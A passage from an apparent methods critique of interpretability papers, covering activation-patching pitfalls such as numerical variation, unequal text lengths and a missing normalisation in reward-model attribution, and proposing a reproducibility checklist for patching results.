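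The unpatched runs also show a sign of numerical variation. The models always chose the most likely token, so the random seed should have had no effect, but reruns with other seeds changed the difference between modes by up to 0.55 percentage points, or about three of the 541 prompts. Numerical variation could even explain the gap between the two kinds of instruction. In the patched runs for exact form, the model reasons before answering, so small differences have more text to grow in. Regenerating every failed answer without a patch would test this. The paper's comparison of the two modes doesn't depend on the patching.

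The appendix also describes optional single-head patching, which splits the attention output into equal blocks after the projection. The projection has already mixed the heads, so each block contains contributions from all of them.

Nadaf's appendix reports software versions better, but it omits text lengths, which matter more. His main finding is that a component's attribution score does not predict its patching effect. The average rank correlation between the two was −0.256 for one reward model, Skywork, and −0.027 for another, ArmoRM. In one Skywork example, the last-layer MLP had the highest attribution, 5.60, but patching the late MLPs had almost no effect. He explains this as redundancy, with other components compensating for the patched ones.

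The handling of unequal lengths could produce the same pattern. Suppose the preferred text has 120 tokens and the rejected one has 100. Copying from the rejected run into the preferred run replaces positions 1 to 100, but the model computes the reward from position 120. In the last layer, no attention follows the MLP, so changes at earlier positions can't reach the last one, and the patch has exactly zero effect however much that MLP contributes. If the rejected text is longer, the patch reaches the last position but inserts a state from the middle of the rejected text. The lengths of the tested pairs would show whether this explains the result.

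The metric also has a problem. Nadaf describes a test that checks whether the attribution scores and the bias add up to the model's reward. But his formula projects the residual stream onto the reward direction without the final normalisation that the model applies. If the stream is (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 1), the scores add up to 7. With RMSNorm and a gain of 1, the reward is 1.98. Either the code does something that the paper doesn't describe, or the test should fail. If the code omits the gain, as the formula does, the attribution ranking may also be wrong, which would affect the comparison with patching.

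### Is released code enough?

A paper with public code can reasonably give a fixed commit, with a file that pins every library version, instead of listing every flag in the text. Code is more precise than prose, and anyone who repeats the experiment will need it.

The code is often missing when readers need it. Senthil Kumar promises to release it once the paper is accepted. Marín refers to released code in the appendix but offers it on request in the reproducibility statement. Code without pinned versions is also incomplete, since the same loading call can produce a different model after an update.

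More importantly, code shows what a script did, but readers need a written description to know what the researcher meant it to do. The descriptions alone were enough to reveal the problems in the two appendices above. Someone who only re-ran the code might have reproduced the same numbers and taken them as confirmation.

The other objection, that the list would slow exploratory work, is fair for measuring a noise floor every time, since a researcher may run hundreds of patches in a day and discard most of them. But a short function can record the versions, loading options, token ids and number formats automatically. The fourth and fifth checks also take little compute. In the experiment with 204 patches, one self-patch and one full replacement per layer add 24 runs, or about 12%. Leaving these checks until publication is risky, because a researcher who gets zeros from a hook that never ran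 may abandon a good idea.

### A minimum, and extras for strong claims

Every published result should come with the model revision, library versions, loading call, hook point, positions, token ids, source or ablation value, metric, number format, and clean and corrupted metric values. It should also pass a self-patch check and, where the prompts allow it, a full-replacement check. If the metric depends on generated text, the result should also come with the kernel, the batch size and a rerun without a patch.

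Further checks depend on the claim:

- A claim that a patch has no effect needs a patch at the same hook point that is known to have one.
- A small effect, or a ranking of components with similar scores, needs a noise floor and a repeat in float32.
- A claim about a head based on zero ablation needs results with both raw and processed weights, or a repeat with mean ablation.
- A comparison between model families needs hooks on the same side of each normalisation step.
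- A result from a newly supported architecture needs a component-by-component comparison with HuggingFace on the trained model, not on a small random copy.
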